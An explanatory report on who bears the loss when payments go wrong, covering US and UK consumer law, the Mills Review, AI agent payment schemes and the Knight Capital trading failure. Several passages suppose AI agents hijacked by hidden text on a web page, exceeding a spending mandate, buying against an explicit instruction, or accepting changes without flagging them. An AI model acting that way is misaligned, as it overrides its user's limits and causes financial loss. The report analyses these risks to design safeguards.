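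Regulation E might already make some agent providers pay for their agents' mistakes. Its definition of a "financial institution" includes a non-bank company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. An agent provider that issues its own payment card or wallet could fit that description, and would have to investigate errors. If it also runs the agent that made the mistake, it can hardly argue that the customer handed her card to an outsider. The same applies to a bank that offers its own agent. The official commentary says that a customer has no liability for "erroneous or fraudulent transfers" by a bank's employee. Software is not an employee, but it would be strange if a bank could avoid this rule by replacing the employee with an agent.

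### Regulators and courts

The CFPB has not settled how these rules apply to AI agents. In January 2025 it proposed an interpretive rule that would have applied Regulation E more broadly to new kinds of digital payment (Payments Dive), but it withdrew the proposal that May (Regulatory Report). Venable's *CFPB Agenda Shows Where Existing Rules May Change* (2026) describes no rulemaking on AI agents, although the agency is reopening its rules on prepaid accounts and on consumers' rights to share their financial data. In November 2026 Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents and described the test of implied or apparent authority as untested for them.

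In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster questioned whether the law is clear enough about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, has asked Congress to monitor agents closely and to reject any safe harbour for companies that use AI. It argues that existing consumer law already applies to these companies. That is true, but existing law also includes the exception that leaves the user with the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

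States may act before federal regulators do. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, wants to keep long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows. In July 2026, a New York court let the state's attorney general proceed with most of a lawsuit over fraud on Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts. The suit is against Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, not the customers' banks (Consumer Finance Monitor, *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the operator did anything wrong. If the state wins, its attorney general could try similar claims against a company whose agents repeatedly overspend, without waiting for the CFPB to change Regulation E.

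## UK refunds for people tricked into paying

If a criminal tricks an American customer into sending money, Regulation E usually gives her no refund. British law was much the same until October 2024. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a UK bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but they don't require a refund if the customer authorised the payment because someone lied to her. Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim sends ("pushes") the money from her own account. UK consumers lost £460 million to it in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026).

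### Mrs Philipp's £700,000

In February 2018 a man phoned Robin Philipp, claiming to be investigating a fraud for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. He convinced Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". In March Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and sent £400,000 and then £300,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. A police officer had already warned the couple, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate. They lost most of their life savings.

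Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have carried out her instructions when it had good reason to think someone was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, held that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction, whether or not the payment is wise. A person who pays because of a lie still intends to pay, so she has a claim against the fraudster, who has usually disappeared, but not against the bank. The court let Mrs Philipp pursue only a smaller claim, that Barclays was too slow in trying to recover the money after she reported the fraud.

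Leggatt thought regulators and Parliament should decide whether banks should refund such victims. Some banks already did so under a voluntary code from 2019. Frontier Economics found that the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%. Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament had passed an Act requiring the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make refunds compulsory.

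### A £10,000 claim

The scheme began on 7 October 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money between UK accounts. The payment must go through Faster Payments, the system behind most online bank transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large transfers. The victim must normally claim within 13 months.

Suppose a caller pretends to be from a woman's bank and persuades her to send £10,000 to an account he controls at another bank. Her own bank normally has five business days to refund her, or longer if it needs more information. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and if it deducts the full amount, she gets £9,900 back. Her bank then recovers half of that from the bank that received the money, so each bank pays £4,950. She deals only with her own bank and doesn't have to prove that either bank did anything wrong.

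Her bank can refuse to refund her if it can prove she was grossly negligent, which means far more than ordinary carelessness. The scheme expects customers to pay attention to specific warnings, report a scam promptly, answer reasonable questions, and agree to a police report if asked. If her bank had told her that this payment looked like a "safe account" scam and she had sent the money anyway, the bank could argue gross negligence. A generic warning that appears before every transfer should not be enough.

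If she was vulnerable in a way that made it materially harder to protect herself, for example because she was recently bereaved, her bank can't refuse the refund because she was careless, and it can't deduct the excess. She gets £10,000, and each bank pays £5,000.

Under the scheme, banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may pay more. Over 99% of eligible claims fall below this limit, so it affects few people. It matters less than the scheme's exclusions, which include payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. The scheme would therefore not have helped Mrs Philipp, whose money went to the Emirates.

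### Refunds and fraud since 2024

In the scheme's first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams, according to the PSR (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days. Claims rose at first but have since been fairly steady, with about 58,400 eligible claims in the first quarter of 2026.

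The 88% figure leaves out claims that banks rejected. Frontier Economics, which the PSR commissioned to evaluate the scheme, used a wider measure that includes scams outside the rules, and found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms. This is partly because firms record scams differently, but also because they apply the exceptions differently, so a victim's chance of a refund still depends on their bank.

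There is little sign so far of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and only 2% in the first quarter of 2026. But Frontier Economics also cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. People who don't know about the refunds can't become careless because of them, so this might change as awareness grows.

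The evaluation found that the value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported more scam claims in 2025, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. That can be years after the payment, because victims of investment scams often take that long to realise what has happened. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment, which is better for judging a new rule but misses scams that nobody has reported yet.

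The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that it caused the fall in fraud is that the drop was largest at the firms where fraud had been worst, which had the most to gain from improving. Receiving banks also had a new reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money, since they had rarely paid for such losses before.

Frontier Economics estimates that the scheme costs firms an extra £44–56 million a year to run, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million. This estimate is quite fragile. Scams using international payments, which the scheme doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year. If the scheme caused all of that growth, and unreported scams fell as much as reported ones, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit, because fraud would probably have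 grown without the scheme.

### The EU's narrower refund

On 27 November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation with its own refund right. It does not yet apply, because firms get a transition period of more than a year after formal adoption.

The European right covers a customer whom a fraudster deceives by posing as her bank, provided she reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. She gets the full amount, without the UK's £85,000 cap, so in the worked example she would get £10,000. If the caller had posed as a builder or a new boyfriend, she would have a claim in the UK but probably not in the EU, unless her bank had failed to put proper fraud controls in place.

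The EU also lets a bank that has refunded a victim recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The UK scheme has no equivalent, and some of Frontier Economics' interviewees complained that it leaves out the platforms and phone companies through which many scams start. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

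Another provision could apply to some companies that provide payment agents. A firm that supports payments without ever holding the money can be liable, up to the value of the payment, if it fails to support the required identity checks on a customer. This wouldn't help a user whose agent passed every check and then bought the wrong thing.

### When an agent pays against its user's wishes

Suppose again that a user lets an agent spend £200 on a hostel, and the agent misreads the instruction and sends £2,000 by bank transfer. The UK scheme doesn't cover her loss, because nobody deceived anyone. The hostel is an honest business, and the scheme excludes disputes over the terms of goods or services. The scheme also doesn't cover card payments.

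She would have to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the central problem is determining when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority. This depends on how three sets of rules in the 2017 regulations interact: those on consent, the customer's duty to follow the bank's terms, and who pays for unauthorised transactions.

A customer consents in the form she and the bank have agreed. If the agent used her login correctly, the bank will argue that she gave consent in that form, even if she says she consented only to £200. Under the regulations, a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. But if the bank's terms prohibit sharing a login, it can argue that she deliberately broke them, which could leave her with the whole loss.

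That argument no longer applies if the bank approved the agent's access. She might then be better protected than an American customer, because the UK regulations have no express equivalent of the US exception for a customer who hands over her card.

The scheme covers a consumer whom someone has manipulated or deceived into authorising a payment. If hidden text on a web page hijacks her agent, it deceives the software rather than her. A bank might therefore argue that the payment was authorised because her agent made it, but that she has no scam claim because nobody tricked her. A court or ombudsman should not accept both arguments. If the agent's payment counts as hers, she should also count as deceived when the agent was. Otherwise, the payment was unauthorised and she is owed a refund without the £85,000 cap.

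Leggatt's judgment also helps the user a little. English courts have long held that a bank must check with a customer before paying if it has good reason to think her human agent is cheating her. Leggatt explained that nobody gives an agent authority to act dishonestly. An LLM agent that misreads a price is neither dishonest nor legally an agent, so this rule doesn't apply directly.

However, Mrs Philipp could not argue that the size and destination of her transfers should have stopped Barclays, because she knew about both. When an agent pays a stranger overnight, the bank may know these details while the user does not. Leggatt left open whether a bank must hold back a payment when it knows something that would make the customer change her mind. This looks like the most promising argument for users under existing case law, though it would only cover payments that looked odd to the bank.

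Extending the scheme itself to agents' mistakes would be harder to justify, because the receiving bank pays half of the refund. That makes sense when the bank has given an account to a criminal, but not when an agent's mistake sends money to a legitimate business such as a hostel.

The evaluation strengthens the case for making the agent's provider liable, because it suggests that firms prevent more losses when they have to pay for them. One workable approach might be for the bank to refund the user quickly and then recover the money from the provider. But the reassuring data on carelessness would not apply to users who merely regret a purchase.

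### The Mills Review

In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review its board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to lead. Mills concludes that the existing regulatory framework is sound but that the payment rules assume a human approves each transaction. In open banking, which lets people give other companies access to their accounts, the customer has to click "approve". This works badly for an agent that may act days or weeks after the customer instructs it.

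Mills argues that, besides asking whether the customer consented, a firm must now be able to show that the agent's action fell within a valid, current and properly limited delegation. The UK has no standard way to record such a delegation. It also has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank can't easily tell a genuine agent's request from an impersonator's.

Mills mostly describes the liability problem. A bank that can't tell who will pay for an outside agent's mistake will probably make the customer confirm every step. That protects the customer but removes most of the reason to use an agent. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the review, 20% said they would probably or definitely use AI that acted on its own within preset goals, while 67% were worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong. One focus group member wondered whether users would be protected or had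 "signed this secret waiver".

The worry is reasonable because many general-purpose chatbots and agents are outside the FCA's remit, where users may have no formal route to compensation. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) says Mills recommended that the FCA review the limits of its remit within three to six months. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says, less accurately, that the FCA will do so.

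Mills also recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents. The framework would require a mandate that records what the user has allowed the agent to do and on what conditions. The user could limit and revoke this mandate. The framework would also clarify how existing duties apply when an agent causes a loss. Mills prefers to develop the standards through open finance, a planned extension of open banking to products such as savings and insurance, but concedes that people may adopt agents before those standards are ready.

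The FCA has been cautious. In March 2026 it promised to consider whether agent payments need new or different rules, which Payment Expert (2026) called the FCA's most concrete AI policy commitment to date. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) presents Mills's proposals as recommendations for its board to consider and does not commit the FCA to any of them.

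The government could change the law. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) opened eight days after the review came out. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the Treasury is asking whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions need to change for agents. Pinsent Masons reports that the government wants industry to lead on standards but is open to legislating. A law defining when an agent's payment is unauthorised would help users most, because the duty to refund depends on that definition.

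## Payment schemes written for AI agents

Card networks and technology companies have been writing their own rules for who pays for an agent's mistakes, without waiting for the Treasury or the CFPB to decide. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes a good test case for these rules. A user asks her agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags without flagging the change. The user had authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

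### Chargebacks and the chip-card liability shift

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard allocate losses by contract. The bank that issued the card (the issuer) and the bank that handles a merchant's card payments (the acquirer) both agree to the network's rules, and the acquirer binds the merchant through a separate contract. These rules apply in addition to the cardholder's statutory dispute rights.

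The basic tool is the chargeback, which starts when a cardholder tells her issuer that something is wrong with a charge. According to the US bank Chase, the usual grounds include goods that never arrived or were not as described, billing errors, recurring charges after a cancellation, and fraud. If her complaint fits one of the card network's grounds, the issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest this with evidence, such as a signed receipt.

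The holiday fits none of these grounds. The flights and hotel were as described, and she can't honestly call it fraud because she asked for the trip. Suresh, who leads agentic commerce at Worldpay, a payment processor for merchants, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that merchants can often win disputes over things that an agent bought and the shopper didn't like. But Suresh notes that issuers tend to side with the cardholder when no record shows what she authorised. Without such a record, she might get her money back even though she has no valid ground for a dispute.

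Networks can also reassign a loss to change how companies behave. Older payment cards kept their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy, but it only helps if the card has one and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Issuers usually bore the cost of counterfeit cards, so shops had little reason to buy new terminals. From October 2015, the main networks in the United States charged certain counterfeit losses to whichever side had not adopted chips. If a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and spent $900 in a shop that could only read stripes, the loss moved from the issuer to the shop's side. If the shop had a chip terminal but the issuer had not put a chip on the card, the issuer paid.

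Chip terminals went from uncommon to standard in American shops within a few years, and counterfeit fraud fell steeply in the shops that had them. Wagman credits the rule with creating a powerful incentive to upgrade. It is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused, because banks were sending out chip cards at the same time, and some criminals moved to online fraud, where the chip doesn't help. Still, the threat of paying for counterfeits is a plausible reason so many shops bought terminals. The rule was also easy to apply, since a shop either had a chip terminal or did not, whereas it is much harder to establish whether an agent misread an instruction.

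### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is now taking over its standardisation. AP2 records the user's permission in mandates, each with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. If anyone alters a mandate after it is signed, the signature no longer matches.

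There are two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for a purchase made while the user is away, which would work roughly like this for the flights:

1. The user describes the trip, and the agent turns her request into conditions. The draft Checkout Mandate might contain the dates, and the draft Payment Mandate the budget and the card.
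2. An approval screen shows her both drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them with her key. These mandates are "open" because nobody has chosen a particular flight yet. They name the agent's own key, so another program can't use them.
3. The agent chooses flights, and the airline signs a checkout that lists what it is selling and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates with its own key, one to accept this checkout and the other to pay for it.
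5. The company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with her conditions and issues a token that stands in for the card number. The card network may check the payment too.
6. The airline compares the checkout with her conditions, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase.
7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

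If the user is present, she sees the final checkout and signs the closed mandates herself. A merchant can also bring her back to decide if it can't tell whether an offer meets her conditions, for example when a concert has three sets of seats that all count as close to the stage.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code has to run the checks, and the approval screen can't use a language model. This is a good defence against prompt injection. If a hijacked agent tried to send $2,000 against a $200 limit, the wallet's check would refuse the payment, although it wouldn't stop the agent from wasting $200.

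AP2 does not settle who bears the loss from a disputed payment, and its current specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope. An earlier version included a table that was meant to show how liability could be allocated, but the table listed only the evidence for each kind of dispute, and every network was to write its own liability contracts. That version also proposed that accountability should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the issuer, and on the AI agent only if the agent got an important decision wrong. It did not list the agent's provider, although the agent itself has no money to cover a loss.

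AP2 works with any payment method, so a user's rights under the same mandate can also differ greatly depending on how the agent pays. One of AP2's published samples uses x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for paying in stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar). The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that x402 has no chargebacks, so a user whose agent paid that way would have an excellent record of the purchase but no chargeback process in which to use it.

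### What a signed mandate proves

Suppose the user wanted to travel on 11–13 June and the mandate gave those dates, but the agent chose flights a week later. The airline's check should reject the booking before she pays anything. If the airline skipped the check, the mandate is strong evidence that it sold her something outside her conditions. So a mandate with the right dates would probably have prevented the worst part of the loss.

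But the agent drafts the mandate. If she asked for "the weekend after school finishes" and the agent worked out the wrong date, the approval screen would show 18–20 June, and she might well approve it without checking a calendar. The signed record would then prove that she authorised the wrong weekend. She would be worse off than with no record, because without one the issuer might have given her the benefit of the doubt. As Wagman argues, a signature can't prove that the agent interpreted her preferences correctly or acted in her interest.

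Ordinary code can't check whether a hotel is "near the beach", so AP2 requires anyone who adds a new type of condition to define how to test it. "Within one kilometre of the beach" would work, but someone would have to think to write it. The checked bags would also need their own condition. The airline, which gained from dropping the bags, would be responsible for checking it.

A mandate's value as evidence also depends on whose key signed it. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. This is convenient, and the signature may be enough evidence in a dispute between the user and an airline. In a dispute between the user and the provider, however, it proves little more than that the provider says the user approved.

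A mandate also doesn't cover a purchase that bypasses it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to the retailer that the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees valid access and cannot know about the instruction.

### Visa and Mastercard

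Visa's and Mastercard's older rules divide payments into those the cardholder initiates and those a merchant initiates later with her prior permission, such as a monthly subscription payment. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent's purchase fits neither category well. The cardholder isn't there when the agent pays, and she may never have dealt with the merchant the agent picks.

By April 2026, Visa had added provisions on agents to its public rulebook. They require identity verification under the specifications of Visa's agent programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, and a token issued for the purpose. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol gives the merchant signed proof that the network has approved the agent, links the agent to a customer, and protects the payment details. According to FBT Gibbons, it also rejects payments that exceed the user's limits. Mastercard has a similar programme, Agent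 Pay, with its own tokens, but its public processing rules did not mention agents. Banks therefore have to resolve Mastercard disputes over agent payments using rules written for other situations.

These programmes deal with fraud fairly well. Suresh says that if the agent authenticates properly and the network issues the token correctly, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk and the cardholder keeps her chargeback rights. This appeals to merchants, who often bear the cost of fraud in ordinary online sales. But nobody has yet settled who pays when a genuine agent buys the wrong thing. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has set up a task force on agent payments, but these payments still have no equivalent of the chip-card liability shift.

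In the holiday example, these checks would confirm that a genuine agent had spent less than $5,000 with a genuine card. The user would still need to find a chargeback ground that applies.

### American Express's promise

In April 2026 American Express promised to protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error, and called this an industry first. It is the only one of these companies that has offered to pay for ordinary mistakes. It can do this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it both runs the network and issues the eligible cards, so it doesn't need thousands of banks to agree.

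The protection is not yet available, and American Express has not yet published the full terms. Its *The next generation of commerce* gives the main conditions. The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express, and the agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit. The user must also have authenticated a "purchase intent", a record of what they wanted, and American Express must have received it. In an interview with This Week in Fintech, an American Express executive gave the example of a customer who wants a flight once the price falls below a certain level. The agent sends this instruction to American Express, which stores it.

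An error qualifies if the purchase deviates from that intent. The user must first try to return the purchase, if possible. American Express will then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

If the user's intent specified 11–13 June and the agent booked the following weekend, the user should get back the cost of the flights and perhaps any cancellation fee the hotel charged. If she had only asked for a hotel "near the beach", American Express could treat that as subjective. If the agent recorded the wrong weekend in the intent and she authenticated it, the booking matched the intent, so she probably wouldn't be covered.

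The exclusion for subjective requests sensibly keeps out claims for purchases that people merely regret. But it removes cover from the tasks where an agent's judgement is most useful, and leaves it for tasks such as buying a specified flight on a specified date, which few people need an LLM agent to do.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI has avoided much of the problem by making the user approve every purchase. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US Pro subscribers who use its "dots" agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never has access to the actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with her face or fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

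In OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, the merchant remains the seller and handles refunds and cancellations, while the card issuer handles disputes. The Wallet accepts credit cards but not debit cards, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean developers' forum post summarizing OpenAI's help pages. Excluding debit cards benefits users, because US law gives credit card holders better grounds than debit card holders for disputing an agent's purchase.

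It doesn't give them a claim against OpenAI. The company's service terms require users of dots to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Users are also liable for the transactions the agents make for them.

In the holiday case, the approval step gives the user a chance to notice the wrong weekend before she pays, which is better than any refund. But if she misses it, her approval is strong evidence against her. The same logic applies in an example from the earlier version of AP2, where an agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones and the main evidence is a cart with the wrong shoes, signed by the user.

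Someone approving her sixth booking of the evening may check little more than the total, like a hurried clinician signing off on software's advice, and could easily overlook a missing suitcase. Her approval might even weaken a later claim on an American Express card. The company would have to decide whether her "intent" was her original request for a beach holiday or the flights she approved with her fingerprint.

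OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and delegate purchases in advance. Wagman thinks the requirement that users approve every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs such approval is only "a faster checkout button". The Wallet's current approach to agent error depends on that approval, so OpenAI will need a new approach when it drops the requirement.

The table shows who is likely to bear each kind of loss under the schemes as they stand.

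| Scheme | Fraud | Agent error | Merchant failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method, but the mandate may show who was at fault | Depends on the payment method |
| Visa and Mastercard programmes | Usually the issuer, if the agent authenticated properly | Unresolved, and probably the user if no chargeback ground fits | The merchant, through a chargeback |
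| American Express | Ordinary card rules apply | American Express, once the protection starts and if its conditions are met | The merchant, through a dispute |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Ordinary card rules apply | The user, unless the merchant agrees to a refund | The merchant, through a dispute with the issuer |

### Who should write the rules

Private rules are quick to make. Visa's rulebook covered agents by April 2026, while the CFPB still has no rule on them. Private rules also suit the problem of recognising genuine agents, because everyone involved has a reason to agree on a method: the merchant wants the sale, the network wants the payment and the provider wants its agent to work. Merchants have spent about 15 years building systems to keep bots out, and those systems may now turn away agents acting for paying customers.

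Any allocation of liability benefits one party at another's expense. Wagman argues that private standards are "structurally weak on liability" because everyone involved in setting them would prefer someone else to pay. The schemes mostly fit this argument. AP2 specifies in great detail who must check each signature, but not who must repay a user who loses $5,000. OpenAI's terms make users responsible, though users had no part in writing them.

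The chip-card rule is the best counterexample, because it was a private rule that moved large losses onto businesses that would rather not have paid. But the card networks could impose it because banks and merchants had already agreed to follow their rules and could not easily do without cards. An agent's provider, which is best placed to prevent a misreading, may have no contract that binds it to the networks' rules.

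The networks have some power over providers because they decide which agents can get a token, and they could require a provider to accept liability before its agent is registered. Under a rule modelled on the chip-card shift, the provider might pay when its agent breaks a mandate, and the merchant might pay when it accepts an order without checking a mandate. Both tests would be fairly easy to apply. The rule would cover a mandate that itself contains the wrong weekend only if the provider also had to keep the user's original request and pay if the mandate misstated it.

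The networks might not do this, because they want popular agents to use their cards and a strict rule might push providers towards systems like x402. Even a generous private promise also gives users little security. American Express, for example, reserves the right to change its terms at any time.

Wagman would add a duty of loyalty, which would require an agent to serve its user's interests and its provider to disclose payments from merchants. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases for now. If a provider later earned a commission from the airline, it would profit from the flights booked for the wrong weekend, and a signed mandate would not show this.

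## Knight Capital and the US market access rule

Since 2010, a US federal rule has made the broker that connects a trading program to an exchange responsible for stopping the program's mistaken orders. The best-known failure under this rule was at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

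### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the market. SMARS split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, so if a customer wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. A counter tracked how many shares had traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, later traced the failure to a SMARS function called Power Peg. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors'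 orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on, and Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On seven servers the flag now started the new code, while on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

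At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Some orders for pre-market trading had triggered them. Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and the first came early enough to leave nearly an hour and a half to find the eighth server. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

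When the market opened, that server began filling customers' orders and kept trading after they were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were full but never passed this to SMARS. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account for trades that Knight could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display any limits, so they had to know the limits already.

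Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, and its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders began to multiply. The old code was the dangerous version, so undoing the latest change made the problem worse, though it is usually a sensible response to a new fault.

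By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, it had turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue. Some brokers had been letting clients trade under the broker's identity without checking the orders first. The rule covers those orders and the broker's own trading.

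The market access rule requires brokers to have pre-trade controls, automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches the market. These must block any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, and any order that looks like an error because of its price, size or similarity to orders already sent. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a client can't insist on using its own. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

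The main parts of the rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's software failed. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The findings match the requirements closely:

| Requirement | Knight's failure |
|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed preset capital limits | The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop an order |
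| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Knight checked orders on their way into SMARS but did not compare them with the orders coming out |
| Manage the other risks of market access | Knight had no second check on new SMARS code, no retest of old code and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Keep a written description of the controls | The description left out important systems and was sometimes wrong |
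| Review the controls regularly | The reviews did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The missing capital limit probably mattered most. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped it almost immediately. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped it in under a minute and a half, with a loss of about $14 million if the loss had stayed in proportion to the position. Such a limit works even if nobody at the firm remembers that Power Peg exists.

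One of Knight's controls limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the current market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Even if it had applied, it would not have helped much, because most of the damage came from repeating orders and not from the price of any one order.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

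The certification is meant to give a chief executive a personal reason to ask such questions. Knight's chief executive signed a badly worded form without noticing the mistake, and eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error. The SEC accepted that the drafting error was unintentional. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification, so a signature without good testing behind it gives little assurance.

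### Who bore the loss

The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within days, a group of investors put in $400 million for securities convertible into roughly 70% of the company. The existing shareholders therefore bore much of the loss. Knight could hardly recover it from a supplier, since its own staff had written and installed the code.

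Exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, so most of the firms and people who traded with Knight kept the favorable prices they got. Investors who did not trade with Knight were also affected. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. The SEC found that some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The $12 million penalty went to the US Treasury, so it did not compensate anyone who had overpaid.

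The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost, so it probably gave firms little extra reason to be careful. The settlement's other terms may have been more useful. They required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives.

A rule is needed for two reasons, even though the firm bears its own trading losses. First, shareholders can't lose more than their investment. If a broker fails, the rest of the loss falls on its creditors and trading partners, and the shareholders have no reason to take that part into account. Second, firms can be bad at preparing for rare failures, even when doing so costs little. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the event.

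### Why the broker and not the author of the code

Knight was both the broker and the author of the code, so its case doesn't show how the rule works when the two roles belong to different companies. If a trading firm writes a program that sends faulty orders through a broker, the SEC can hold the broker responsible for letting them through, even though the broker had no part in writing the program.

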